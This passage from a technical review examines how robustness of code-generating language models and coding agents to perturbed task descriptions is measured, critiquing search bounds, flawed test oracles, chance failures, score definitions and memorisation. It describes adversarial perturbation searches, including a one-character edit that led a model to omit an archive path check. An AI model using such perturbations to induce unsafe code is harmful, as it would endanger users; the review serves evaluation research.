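The distance the search finds is only an upper bound on the true minimum, because a missing variant might be a closer failure. This hardly matters for word edits, since no failure can be closer than one word, but with the other measures a missing variant may be much closer to the original than the first failure found.

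Paul and colleagues argue that their estimates are accurate because the average distances at the last success and the first failure differ by less than 5%. But a small gap only shows that the tested variants lie close together. Suppose the search finds a success at distance 4.9 and a failure at distance 5, but a variant at distance 1, missing from the list, would also have failed. The gap is 2%, yet the estimate is five times too large. The theorem behind the argument assumes that the last success lies within the true safe distance, and an incomplete list cannot guarantee this.

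A search that tries too few changes can easily miss a failure. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* tried 18 small changes at each token of its prompts. At most of the positions where any change affected the result, only a few of the 18 did, so a search that used only five of the 18 could miss every change that had an effect there.

There is no lower bound for the four code generators. A lower bound would show how much an upper bound could overstate the distance. La Malfa and colleagues computed both for small text classifiers. Their lower bound is a distance within which no change to a word's vector can alter the label, and their upper bound comes from the nearest harmful word that a search found. The lower and upper bounds averaged 0.018 and 0.951 of the largest possible distance for one set of film reviews, and 0.001 and 0.679 for one set of news texts. The true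 values could lie almost anywhere in between. The gap is wide partly because the lower bound also covers vectors that match no word, and partly because the upper bound equals the largest possible distance wherever the search failed.

### Failures that may not be failures

An incomplete list of variants makes a model look more robust than it is, while a variant that changes the task makes it look less robust. Swapping a word for one of its GloVe neighbours can change the task, since the neighbours can include opposites. La Malfa and colleagues point out that "good" and "bad" can end up close together because they occur in the same contexts.

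Paul and colleagues use the example "Write a Java program to replace a specified character with another character". Their list includes "protagonist" for "character" and gives "and" as the nearest neighbour of "with". Replacing only "with" produces a request to replace a specified character and another character, which leaves out what should take their place. They keep such variants, arguing that users also choose wrong words, but few users would type "protagonist" here.

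A small share of variants that change the task could produce the whole result. If one variant in 15 described a different program, a perfect model would be marked as failing after about 15 runs on average, which is what the experiment found for all four models. Paul and colleagues don't report how many of their variants preserve the task, so readers can't tell how much of the measured fragility is real.

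The definition of failure adds to the uncertainty because it counts some improvements as failures, namely when the model's first program is wrong and a reworded description leads to a correct one. In a later passage, Paul and colleagues instead describe a comparison with the benchmark's reference program, which would avoid this. But according to Ghosh Paul and colleagues, the reference solutions for the forum questions are untested.

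One result suggests that such improvements were not the main cause. Paul and colleagues compared the structure and data flow of the programs generated just before and at the first failure with those of the reference solution. In most cases, the failing program was much further from the reference solution than the one before it. If most failures had been corrections, it should have been closer. In some cases it was closer, however, and a variant that changed the task would also have produced a program further from the reference solution.

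Some first failures may also be due to chance, since Paul and colleagues report no repeated runs of the unchanged descriptions. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* checked for this by generating three programs from each unchanged prompt at temperature 0. The test results differed in only 2 of 324 cases.

All four models in the Java experiment date from 2023 or earlier, so the distances are weak evidence about current code generators. Newer models can still be vulnerable to tiny changes. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* included two more recent open models, Qwen3-Coder 30B and gpt-oss 120B, and found single-character changes that turned working programs into failing ones. Other changes left the program working but unsafe. In a task about unpacking an archive, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" led the older DeepSeek-Coder 33B to omit the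 check that stops the archive from writing files outside its folder.

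## Deciding that a program has failed and computing a score

Every attack depends on a test oracle, the procedure that decides whether a generated program counts as correct. For code generators, this is usually a set of unit tests. Tests can accept a wrong program, which hides a failure, or reject a correct one, which creates a false failure. Even with perfect tests, a model that samples its programs at random will sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the wording of the task.

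### Wrong programs that pass

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) showed how much HumanEval's tests miss. In one task, the program must return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program sorted them correctly but then converted the result to a set, a Python type that doesn't keep its elements in order. It passed all the task's tests but failed a new one in which both lists were 6, 8, 1.

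The researchers built a system called EvalPlus to generate more tests. EvalPlus first gave ChatGPT each reference solution and asked it for difficult inputs. It then varied these inputs, for example by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. For each input, it compared the generated program's output with the reference solution's. The added inputs raised the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764.1.

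The new tests lowered pass@k by up to 19.3–28.9%, depending on *k*. They also changed the ranking of the 26 models. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests but overtook it on the new ones. A reduced set averaging 16.1 tests per task was almost as effective as the full set, which is useful for attacks that have to check many programs.

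Those models are now old, but tests still let wrong programs through. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) took 300 random problems and measured the share of wrong programs that passed every test for each problem. Extra tests cut the average share from 8.27% to 2.11%, but it stayed above 5% on 27 problems. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) cites a rate of 6.5% for LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated collection of contest problems, based on a sample of 101 programs.

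Suppose that the tests accept a share *w* of all wrong programs, and that a perturbation lowers the true success rate from *p*<sub>0</sub> to *p*<sub>1</sub>. The measured drop is then

$$\bigl[p_0+w(1-p_0)\bigr]-\bigl[p_1+w(1-p_1)\bigr]=(1-w)(p_0-p_1).$$

If *w* is 8%, a true drop of 10 points appears as 9.2, a small error. But the formula assumes that the tests catch the same share of wrong programs before and after the attack. If a changed description mainly causes subtle mistakes, the tests will miss a larger share of the wrong programs. For example, a program that looks for words of *more than* 4 characters instead of *at least* 4 passes every test whose text has no 4-character word.

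Weak tests can also make an attack appear to succeed when the model's program was already wrong before the description changed. This happens if the program written from the original description passes by luck, and the one written from the changed description is wrong in a different way and fails.

### Correct programs that fail

Adding tests can only reduce the number of wrong programs that pass, but an incorrect new test can make correct programs fail. Reference solutions can also be wrong, as Liu and colleagues found with some of those in HumanEval.

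Vague descriptions cause a similar problem. A HumanEval description may not specify which inputs are allowed or what the program should do with an invalid one. Two correct programs may then behave differently when given a negative number, and a test with that input would reject at least one of them. EvalPlus therefore adds explicit conditions to the tasks, such as *n* > 0, and discards test inputs that violate them.

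Other descriptions leave out a requirement that the tests check. *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation* trained a small model to detect such gaps and ran it on 197 original MBPP descriptions. It flagged 33, and three researchers confirmed that 24 of these (12% of the sample) were incomplete. On such a task, a harmless rewording may lead the code generation model to switch from the interpretation the tests were written for to another reasonable one. The new program then fails the tests, even though it is a reasonable answer to both descriptions.

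### Comparing with a reference or with the earlier program

Paul and colleagues describe two ways to check the program that a model writes from the changed description. A researcher can compare its results with the expected outputs to see whether it is correct, or with the results of the program written from the original description to see whether the behaviour changed.

| From the original description | From the changed description | Compared with expected outputs | Compared with the earlier program |
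|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | Failure after the change | Failure |
| Wrong | Correct | Improvement | Failure |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | Wrong both times | No failure |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | Wrong both times | Failure |
| Correct | Correct, but different on inputs the task doesn't cover | No failure | Failure if a test uses such an input |

Both methods detect when a correct program becomes wrong, if the tests are good enough. Their results differ in the other four rows, so a consistency score is hard to interpret for a model that often fails on the original descriptions.

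The survey *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023) defines robustness as consistency, meaning that similar prompts should produce similar code, and treats correctness separately. *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation* cites a study of GitHub Copilot by Mastropaolo and colleagues, in which paraphrasing a description changed the code in nearly half of cases but affected its correctness in only 28%. Counting every change in the code as a failure would have overstated the harm.

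Comparing the new program with the earlier one is still useful when a task has no reliable reference solution. The result is then a rate of changed behaviour and shouldn't go in the same table as failure rates.

### Failures that happen by chance

Suppose that a model's program passes with probability 0.9 however the task is worded. If the model writes one program for each of five changed descriptions, all five pass with probability 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%. The success rate on the original description is 90%, so the robust drop is (0.90 − 0.59) ÷ 0.90, or 34%, even though the wording has no effect.

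If *p* is the chance of passing and *s* the number of changed versions, the false drop is

$$\frac{p-p^{s}}{p}=1-p^{\,s-1}.$$

It rises to 61% with ten versions and 98% with 38, the number of changed docstrings per task in ReCode. Wang and colleagues avoided this random variation by generating every program at temperature 0.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much chance affects coding agents' results. These agents are language models that work in a loop, reading and editing files and running commands. Each agent ran ten times, with nothing changed between runs, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which are real problems reported on GitHub.

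One agent, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run but solved only 15.5% of them all five times it was run. Another, Devstral-2, solved 63.5% in an average run and 49.1% all five times. If each run had used a different changed description, these results would look like robust drops of 55% and 23%.

The average success rate isn't enough to predict this false drop. If Devstral-2 had a 63.5% chance of solving each task, it would have solved only about 10% of them five times in a row. It solved 49.1% of them five times in a row because it succeeds on some tasks almost every time and on others almost never. A researcher has to repeat the original runs to measure the false drop for a given model and benchmark.

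### Why temperature 0 is not enough

Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the agents' results repeatable. Across all settings, the gap between an agent's best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the variation at temperature 0 to rounding errors and the way servers batch requests. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and the differences then grew. A single short program has fewer tokens in which to diverge, which may explain why *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* found almost no variation at temperature 0.

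A worst-of-five score is still biased when the model's output is perfectly repeatable. A model that gives `==` and `!=` nearly equal probability always makes the same choice for the same text, but any edit may change that choice. If each edit leads to a correct program with probability 0.9, and so does the original wording, the robust drop is again 34%. *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation* acknowledges that testing at temperature 0 may exaggerate sensitivity on tasks where the model's top choices are nearly tied.

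The failures in this case are real, because a user who typed one of those versions would get a wrong program. But the score doesn't show that typos cause more failures than other edits would. A suitable control is a set of trivial changes, such as an extra space at the end of the description. If five trivial changes cause as many failures as five typos, the failures are not specific to typos.

The bias also works in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues tested models on HumanEval variants in 2025 and reported each model's best score over up to ten versions of a description. DeepSeek-Coder solved 68.0% of the tasks from the original descriptions, but its best score over the versions with typos was 78.8%. The researchers concluded that existing benchmarks don't fairly reflect what models can do, because another wording may work better.

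Chance could explain much of that gain. If a task has a true success rate of 50% under every wording, the best of ten batches of ten programs will have a success rate of 74% on average. One of the changes, removing the worked examples, had only one version per task, so its best score was the same as its average score, 56.3%, which is lower than the original score.

### Choosing tasks by a noisy result

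A similar error arises when researchers choose tasks because their scores fell. *CREME* (2025), which presents a method for making code generators more robust, notes that small changes in the pass rate may be random, so its benchmark includes only prompts whose pass rate fell by more than a threshold.

A threshold reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model solves every task half the time and writes ten programs from each version of the description. By chance alone, 13% of the tasks will show a drop of at least 30 points, and the average drop among them will be 37 points. If the researcher applies a useless defence and runs only the changed descriptions again, about half of the drop will disappear, and the defence will seem to work. The other half comes from lucky results on the original descriptions, and it disappears only if the researcher runs those again too.

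The attack success rate can have the same error because it covers only tasks that the model solved from the original description. Some of those successes were lucky, and the model would probably fail on those tasks if it tried the same description again. Choosing the tasks with one set of runs and measuring the drop with another avoids this error.

### Running the original equally often

The fairest comparison gives the original and changed descriptions the same number of runs. For a worst-of-five score, this means comparing the share of tasks solved in all five runs of the original with the share solved on all five changed versions. In the example with a pass probability of 0.9, both figures are 59%, so there is no false drop.

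*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, August 2026) is a good example of this method. The study changes the existing code that an agent has to repair, not the task description, so its results don't directly measure sensitivity to wording. The same design would work equally well for descriptions.

The changes preserve what the code does. Some resemble ordinary editing, such as swapping the two branches of an if statement or renaming a local variable. Others insert code that never runs. Before using a changed version, the researchers checked that it gave the same results as the original code on the task's tests.

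They tested two agent systems with four language models each, on 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from the related SWE-bench Pro. Each combination of agent and model ran 20 times on a task's original code and once on each of 20 changed versions, for 17,280 runs in total. Claude Opus 4.5 had solved all the tasks before, but the 20 runs on the original code were new, so lucky successes in the selection didn't inflate the measured drop.

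The success rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of agent system, model and benchmark, by up to 6.7 percentage points. Six of these drops were statistically significant (their 95% confidence intervals excluded zero). If the changes had no effect, chance should produce fewer than one such result.

The changed versions ran only once each because this gives the most precise average for a fixed number of runs. Suppose that there are *N* versions with *K* runs each, so the total is *B* = *NK*. Let σ² be the variance of the true success rate from one version to another, and let ν be the average variance between runs of the same version. The variance of the estimated average is

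$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}+\frac{\nu}{NK}=\frac{K\sigma^2+\nu}{B},$$

which is smallest when *K* = 1. For instance, let σ² be 0.04, ν be 0.12 and *B* be 20. Twenty versions with one run each give a standard error of 8.9 points, while four versions with five runs each give 12.6 points. The disadvantage of one run per version is that it can't show which versions are harmful.

### How wide the interval should be

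Mahmud and colleagues calculated the intervals for the average drop with a bootstrap, which simulates repeating the experiment. For each task, they randomly drew 20 new results for the original and 20 for the changed versions, based on the observed success rates. They then recalculated the average drop. They repeated this process 20,000 times and used the middle 95% of the averages as the interval.

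These intervals cover variation between runs but not the choice of tasks. In the combination with the 6.7-point drop, three of the 26 tasks accounted for about two thirds of the drop, with scores on those three falling by an average of nearly 40 points. A different set of 26 tasks might include several tasks with drops that large, or none.

Results for single tasks are much less certain. With 20 runs in each condition, a difference must be at least about 25 points to be significant. Of the 432 single-task comparisons, 14 were significant, and chance alone could produce up to about 22. The study is therefore good evidence of a small average effect, but it can't reliably show which tasks are fragile.

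*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which is variation between runs, from data noise, which is variation due to the choice of questions. More runs reduce only prediction noise. Comparing two results on the same questions reduces data noise, because hard questions lower both scores. This can reveal differences several times smaller than comparing two separate averages can.

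Robustness tests use the same tasks in both conditions, so their analysis should compare the results task by task. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 tasks from the original descriptions and 76 from one set of changed descriptions, with six tasks lost and two gained. The 4-point drop has a margin of error of about 11 points if the two scores are treated as independent, and about 5.5 points if the results are compared task by task. Both intervals include zero, so the drop could be due to chance.

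Many published differences are of this size. In *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation*, ten models each wrote one program per HumanEval task at temperature 0, before and after typos and formatting errors were added. Score changes ranged from -3.7 to +1.8 points, a net difference of at most six tasks out of 164. These results are compatible with a small harmful effect or none, and they can't show which model is more robust. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), which audits a different task, found that drawing a different sample of the same model's output can be enough to change the conclusions.

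### Four scores from the same results

Suppose that a researcher tests a model on 100 tasks with five changed versions of each description and generates one program from each version. The results are:

- The model solves 80 tasks from the original descriptions.
- It solves an average of 76 tasks per set of changed descriptions.
- It solves 64 tasks on all five changed versions, and all 64 are among the original 80.
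- It solves 5 tasks on at least one changed version that it failed on the original.

Sixteen of the 80 tasks therefore fail on at least one changed version. The table gives four scores for these results. The fourth column shows each score's expected value if every run passed with probability 0.9, regardless of the wording.

| Score | Calculation | Result | If wording had no effect | Question it answers |
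|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean drop | 80 − 76 | 4 points | 0 | How much success does a user lose on average with a changed description? |
| Robust drop | (80 − 64) ÷ 80 | 20% | 34% | How much lower is the score if a task counts only when every version works? |
| Attack success rate | 16 ÷ 80 | 20% | 41% | How often can an attacker who tries all five versions break a solved task? |
| Robust relative | (16 + 5) ÷ 100 | 21% | 47% | On how many tasks does the outcome change in either direction? |

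The same results can support a claim that the model has a mean drop of 4 points or that an attacker can break a fifth of its programs. Both are correct, but chance failures don't bias the mean drop, while they can raise the other three scores well above zero even for a model whose performance doesn't depend on the wording.

Researchers can also express the mean drop as a share of the original score, which makes it 5% here. If a report gives only "a drop of 5%", readers can't tell whether the score fell from 80% to 75% or to 76%.

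The robust drop and attack success rate are equal in this example only because all 64 tasks are among the original 80. If the 64 tasks solved on every changed version instead included two of the five newly solved tasks, the model would have kept only 62 of the original 80. The robust drop would still be 20%, but the attack success rate would be 18 ÷ 80, or 22.5%.

Repeated runs of the original descriptions show how much of the drop may be due to chance. Suppose the model solves 70 tasks in all five repeated runs. The fair comparison is then between 70 and 64, a drop of 8.6% instead of 20%. This difference also needs an interval, since another five runs might give 68 or 72.

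The mean drop is the most useful score for assessing the effect on ordinary users, provided that the changed descriptions reflect what people really write. The attack success rate is the most useful for assessing the threat from a deliberate attacker, if it is reported with the number of attempts and the failure rate when the model is given the original description the same number of times. The minimal distance to failure measures how large a change has to be to cause a failure, but chance failures distort it too.

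### When the model has seen the benchmark

A model may solve a benchmark task because its training data contained the solution. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) cites earlier findings that 8% to 18% of HumanEval overlaps directly with training data. This overlap can raise or lower robustness scores.

If a model has memorised the program that goes with a particular description, a small change to the description may stop it from producing that program. The model then looks fragile even if it handles new tasks well. Memorisation may also make a model look robust, because it can still produce the right program for a famous task however many typos the description contains, even if it would fail on a new description with as many typos.

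*Learned or Memorized?* uses fragility as a sign of memorisation. For code generation, it orders five paraphrases of each description by their embedding distance from the original. The model writes three answers at each level, and the sensitivity score is the largest fall in performance from one level to the next. Most of the eight models scored below 0.4 on most code generation benchmarks, but StarCoder scored about 0.8 on APPS.

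According to the paper, StarCoder's training data included APPS, which fits the memorisation explanation. But the data also included CodeContests, and StarCoder's sensitivity stood out only on APPS, so training on a benchmark doesn't always produce a high sensitivity score.

The score also has the worst-of-several bias. It is the largest of several drops, and each level is based on only three answers, so random variation alone would produce a score above zero. Averaging three repetitions, as the researchers did, makes the score steadier but doesn't remove the bias.

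The researchers suggest that high sensitivity may also occur because the model never learned enough to solve the reworded task. They also suggest that a model trained on many copies of a task may tolerate wording close to the original without understanding the task. Sensitivity alone therefore can't show whether a highly sensitive model memorised the task or never learned it, or whether a less sensitive model understands the task or memorised it very thoroughly.

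*Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation* warns of the opposite error, that memorised solutions may make models seem less sensitive than they are. Code Roulette offers some support, since the models' code changed least on the older LeetCode exercises, which they had probably seen. But those exercises may also have been easier or more clearly written.

*Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation* found that removing a requirement lowered the ten models' scores by 7.9 to 15.3 points on HumanEval but by at most 4 points on LiveCodeBench, whose problems are newer. If memorisation mainly hid fragility, the drops should have been larger on LiveCodeBench.

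This doesn't settle the question, because the benchmarks differ in other ways. LiveCodeBench descriptions are longer and include examples that may still convey the missing requirement. The problems are also much harder. StarCoder2, for example, solved only 6.8% of them, so it couldn't have lost 14.7 points, as it did on HumanEval. However, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B lost 14% of its original score on HumanEval and only 4% on LiveCodeBench, so difficulty doesn't explain the whole difference.

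A better test would match old and new tasks for difficulty, length and number of examples, make the same changes to both, and run the originals equally often. The new tasks would have to date from after the model's training data was collected. If the score dropped more on the old tasks, memorisation would be a likely cause of the extra fragility. A larger drop on the new tasks would suggest that memorisation had made the model look less fragile on the old ones.

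## How fragility varies with the model, the task and the setting

Studies from 2025 and 2026 changed one condition at a time, such as step-by-step reasoning, programming language or numerical precision, and kept everything else the same. Most of them used small open models. Other studies went beyond single functions and tested agents, which can read a whole repository and run its tests.

### Reasoning before coding

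Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. This could make a code generator less fragile, because the model may correct a garbled word when it restates the task. It could also make the generator more fragile, because a misreading in the first step carries over into the code.

*Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, from April 2026, compared a prompt that asked for the program alone with one that asked for pseudocode first. The robustness test covered DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on 210 tasks from MHPP (Mostly Hard Python Problems) and 298 from BigCodeBench. The researchers made seven kinds of change to the docstrings and left the function signatures alone. They set no common limit on the size of a change.

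The table gives the average relative change in the score, ignoring its direction.

| Change to the docstring | Program only | Pseudocode first |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped capitals | 9.7% | 12.7% |
| Swapped neighbouring letters | 15.8% | 16.7% |
| Replaced letters | 14.5% | 19.7% |
| Synonyms added | 12.5% | 8.0% |
| Synonyms replacing words | 16.3% | 6.4–8.0% |
| Changed word endings | 10.1% | 22.1% |
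| Translation and back | 10.3% | 6.4% |

The published figure for replaced synonyms with pseudocode is "8028", a misprint. The range in the table follows from its rank among the seven.

Across all seven changes, both columns average about 13%. With pseudocode, damaged letters and word endings have larger effects, while synonyms and translation have smaller ones. The paper suggests that wrong word endings disturb the grammar that a chain of reasoning relies on, but it didn't test this explanation.

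These percentages are weak evidence of fragility because they average the size of the changes and ignore their direction, so chance alone would put them above zero. The scores are also based on few successes. DeepSeek-Coder solved 22 of the 298 BigCodeBench tasks when it generated one program per task at temperature 0.5, so solving two more or two fewer would change its score by 9%. The two prompts differed significantly in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, but the published tests don't show which prompt did better.

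The fixed instructions around the task affected scores as much as the noise did. Without pseudocode, Qwen's score on *unchanged* MHPP tasks rose from 26.2% to 32.4% when the prompt warned that the docstring might contain errors, a relative change of 24% and larger than any in the table. A fair test must therefore use the same instructions with the original and the changed descriptions.

The paper's example shows how a model can change its approach without a clear robustness failure. The task is to schedule jobs that arrive at different times. Qwen's plan was to sort all the jobs by length when it was given the original description, and to step through time when the description had irregular capitals. Both programs are wrong as printed. The first ignores arrival times, and the second never removes a finished job from its list, so its loop doesn't end.

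Asking for pseudocode can also lower the score even when the task description is unchanged. On the original MHPP tasks, CodeLlama 13B's score fell from 17.1% to 8.1%, and GPT-5 mini's fell from 55.2% to 49.0%. The paper suggests that GPT-5 models already plan internally, so requiring an outline only adds chances for error. The paper did not test the GPT-5 models on changed descriptions.

The closest evidence on how built-in reasoning affects fragility comes from outside programming. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mistyped one letter in 10% of the words of reading, common-sense and arithmetic questions. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with reasoning switched off and from 90.5% to 75.8% with high reasoning effort. For the smaller models, inserting "um" or "you know" barely reduced accuracy, so longer prompts did not cause the drop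 from typos.

Zhu and colleagues found that typos did the most damage when the rest of the prompt couldn't replace the lost information. On arithmetic questions, typos in numbers caused most of the failures, although some of them may have changed the correct answer. Task descriptions for code often come with a function signature and worked examples that supply the missing information, so performance could drop less on code generation.

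### Programming languages

ReCode tested only Python. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (Rabbi, Ding and Yang, 2025) applied ReCode's ten kinds of docstring change to the HumanEval tasks in Java, C++ and JavaScript. The table gives the average robust drop over the ten kinds, with five versions for each kind.

| Model | Java | C++ | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
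| InCoder-1B | 90% | 57% | 63% |
| InCoder-6B | 68% | 49% | 58% |
| CodeGen-2B-multi | 45% | 43% | 59% |
| CodeGen-6B-multi | 68% | 44% | 65% |

The paper calls C++ the most fragile language and Java the most resilient, yet C++ has the smallest drop in every row of the docstring results. That ranking better fits the experiment in which the researchers altered partly written code instead, where C++ had the largest drop for three of the four models.

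Even the order in the table is unstable. The models solved only 2% to 16% of the original tasks, and the 90% for InCoder-1B in Java is based on four solved tasks. Rabbi and colleagues reran the programs on a much larger set of tests translated from EvalPlus. On these tests, C++ had the smallest drop for only two of the four models.

The damage looks much greater in the worst-of-five score than in the average. On C++, CodeGen-6B-multi solved 14.0% of the original tasks and an average of 13.9% of the changed ones, but its robust drop, which is based on the worst-of-five score, was 44%. Its average fell further in Java, from 15.9% to 13.0%, and in JavaScript, from 16.5% to 12.9%. The paper describes its decoding as greedy but also gives a temperature of 0.2. If the model sampled at that temperature, some of the worst-of-five losses would be due to chance.

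ReCode's results for InCoder-6B allow a rough comparison with Python, because both studies used the same model, kinds of change and number of versions.

| Change | Python | Java | C++ | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard typos | 36% | 72% | 50% | 57% |
| Swapped neighbouring letters | 32% | 78% | 45% | 57% |
| Random capitals | 36% | 78% | 50% | 71% |
| Synonyms replacing words | 48% | 61% | 55% | 67% |

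Python has the smallest drop in all four rows. InCoder was trained mostly on Python and JavaScript, which could explain Python's advantage, but then JavaScript should also have done better than C++, and it did not. The model solved 25 original tasks in Python and 18 to 21 in each other language, so a few tasks could change the order here too. The temperature may also have differed.

The kind of failure varied more clearly than its frequency. For CodeGen-6B-multi, the share of Java programs that didn't compile rose from 5.5% to 22.0% after the docstring changes, while in C++ it rose from 17.1% to 18.7%. This matters because a user immediately notices when a program won't compile but may miss a wrong result.

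Larger models were not reliably more robust. CodeGen-6B-multi lost a larger share of its tasks than CodeGen-2B-multi in all three languages. In ReCode, CodeGen-16B-mono also lost a larger share than CodeGen-2B-mono.

### Reduced numerical precision

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, often 8 or 4 instead of 16, to save memory. The rounding slightly changes the probability of every token, so when two tokens are almost equally likely, it could make either one the more likely.

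Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller = Weaker?*, compared 12 models before and after quantization. The models had 350 million to 33 billion parameters, and the tasks came from HumanEval and MBPP, with both the original and the extended tests. The researchers used three kinds of change:

- They capitalised up to five letters.
- They replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with synonyms, each with a probability of 15%.
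- They translated the description into German and back.

To compare the two versions of a model, they divided one drop by the other:

$$\text{relative robustness}=\frac{\text{drop in pass@1 at full precision}}{\text{drop in pass@1 after quantization}}.$$

A value above 1 means the quantized model lost less, which happened in 51.59% of the comparisons. The full-precision model lost less in 42.86%, and the rest were ties. The paper concludes that quantized models are often more robust.

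The percentages correspond to 65 comparisons against 54, with seven ties. If neither version were more robust, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time even if the comparisons were independent, which they are not, because the original and extended tests cover the same tasks.

The ratio also doesn't show the size of the drop. One of the highest values, 5.0 for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on translated HumanEval tasks, could mean that the full-precision model lost five tasks and the quantized one lost one, or that they lost 50 and 10. The main results contain only these ratios, so they don't show how much accuracy any model lost to a changed description.

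Models with 1 to 3 billion parameters tended to do better after quantization and those with more than 7 billion tended to do worse, with many exceptions. On HumanEval, the full-precision Llama models did better than the quantized ones in 15 of 18 comparisons.

The paper's opening example is ambiguous. The task is to count the lists "in a given number of lists", and translation changed "given" to "specified". DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B then stopped checking whether each item was a list and returned the length of the input, while the quantized model kept the check. Fang and colleagues treat the shorter program as wrong, but both programs return the expected 4 on the test in the prompt. They differ only if the input contains something other than lists, and the description doesn't suggest that it would.

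### Requests to coding agents

In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) examined 718 opening requests from real sessions with coding agents, which users ask to change existing programs. Of these requests, 88% contained only a statement of the problem, sometimes with minor extra details, and 87% were casual in tone. Only 7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro were that sparse, and 94% were formal.

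The researchers split the text of 381 benchmark tasks into types of information, such as the observed failure, the desired behaviour and the steps to reproduce the bug. They then had GPT-5.4 rewrite the text in a casual style, keeping code, error messages and file paths unchanged. This let them vary the wording and the information separately. Every version of a task kept the same reference fix.

Seven models worked on these tasks through the same simple agent program, with up to 100 steps per attempt and three runs per condition. Every model solved fewer tasks when the requests were as sparse and casual as real ones. The solve rate fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell the most, from 53.9% to 45.9%. The average drop was 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 points for feature requests.

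For four of the models, Kim and colleagues measured the two causes separately. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Model | Bug fixes: casual wording | Bug fixes: desired behaviour removed | Features: casual wording | Features: motivation removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −1.6 | −8.5 | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +0.2 | −7.5 | +0.7 | −7.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | +0.9 | −8.8 | −1.2 | −1.9 |
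| MiMo V2.5 | +0.5 | −7.2 | −3.9 | −1.8 |

Casual wording made no difference to bug fixes on average and lowered performance on feature requests by 1.8 points. None of the eight effects was statistically significant, though a single model could still lose a few points. Removing the description of the desired behaviour lowered performance by 8.0 points on average, and the loss was significant for all four models. Removing the reproduction steps, the details of the user's system and the remaining extra information lowered it by only 1.8 points altogether.

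Only the wording columns measure robustness. The 8-point loss comes from leaving the desired behaviour out of the request, so it reflects a missing requirement rather than sensitivity to phrasing.

The wording result covers one clean rewrite per task that kept all the technical details. It doesn't cover typos, mistaken synonyms or a search for the most harmful phrasing. The realistic requests also averaged 1,417 characters, so changing one word would alter a much smaller share of the text than in a one-sentence MBPP description.

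Wording had a larger effect on agents that handle email and other office tools. *Lost in the Request* (2026) found that indirect phrasing lowered success by 22.4 points on ToolTalk and 10.7 on WorkBench, two tests of tool use. Formal phrasing lowered it by 13.9 and 12.2 points, but casual phrasing had no significant effect, as with coding agents. Indirect phrasing may make it less clear that the user wants the agent to act, so part of its effect could come from a change in meaning.

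### Whether an agent can absorb a changed word

An agent has several chances to recover from a misleading word. If a request misnames a function, the agent can find the right one by searching the repository. It may also learn what the user meant from existing code and documentation, and it can try again if a test fails.

Suppose that a changed word causes a wrong first attempt with probability *q*. The agent notices the mistake with probability *d* and then repairs it with probability *r*. The remaining chance of failure is

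$$q\,(1-d\,r).$$

If *q* is 0.2, *d* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.8, the failure rate falls from 20% to 12%. If *d* is 0, retrying doesn't help. *d* can be 0 when the agent writes its own tests from the same misreading and the existing tests don't cover the affected behaviour.

An agent that takes more steps also has more chances to make a mistake. If it misreads the request, it may go to the wrong file, and everything it does there builds on that mistake.

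Some evidence fits the idea that agents recover. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that coding agents that gather context before editing and check their work more succeed more consistently. But that result concerns ordinary task descriptions, and a model that checks its work may also be better in other ways. The small effect of casual wording in RealSWE also fits the idea, though the same models might have done equally well without running any code.

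In RealSWE, by contrast, six of the seven models took slightly more steps when requests were sparse, but the extra steps didn't make up for the missing information. Mahmud and colleagues also found lower success in most of the combinations they tested, even when the only changes were harmless edits to the existing code.

Running code did not help in a related experiment on arithmetic. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 1,000 school problems in original and modified versions, with changes such as new names or numbers. With plain step-by-step reasoning, accuracy was 1.3 percentage points lower on the modified versions. Writing and running Python, once or repeatedly, did no better, and the differences between the methods were not significant. New numbers change the answer, so the experiment tests whether a model follows a changed task, not whether it ignores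 a harmless change.

None of these studies compared one model's performance on the same original and changed descriptions with and without permission to run code. If changing the description caused a smaller drop in performance when the model could run code, running code would be the likely reason. Without that comparison, it remains unknown how much an agent's ability to run code reduces the effect of a changed word.

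### Tests on the strongest models

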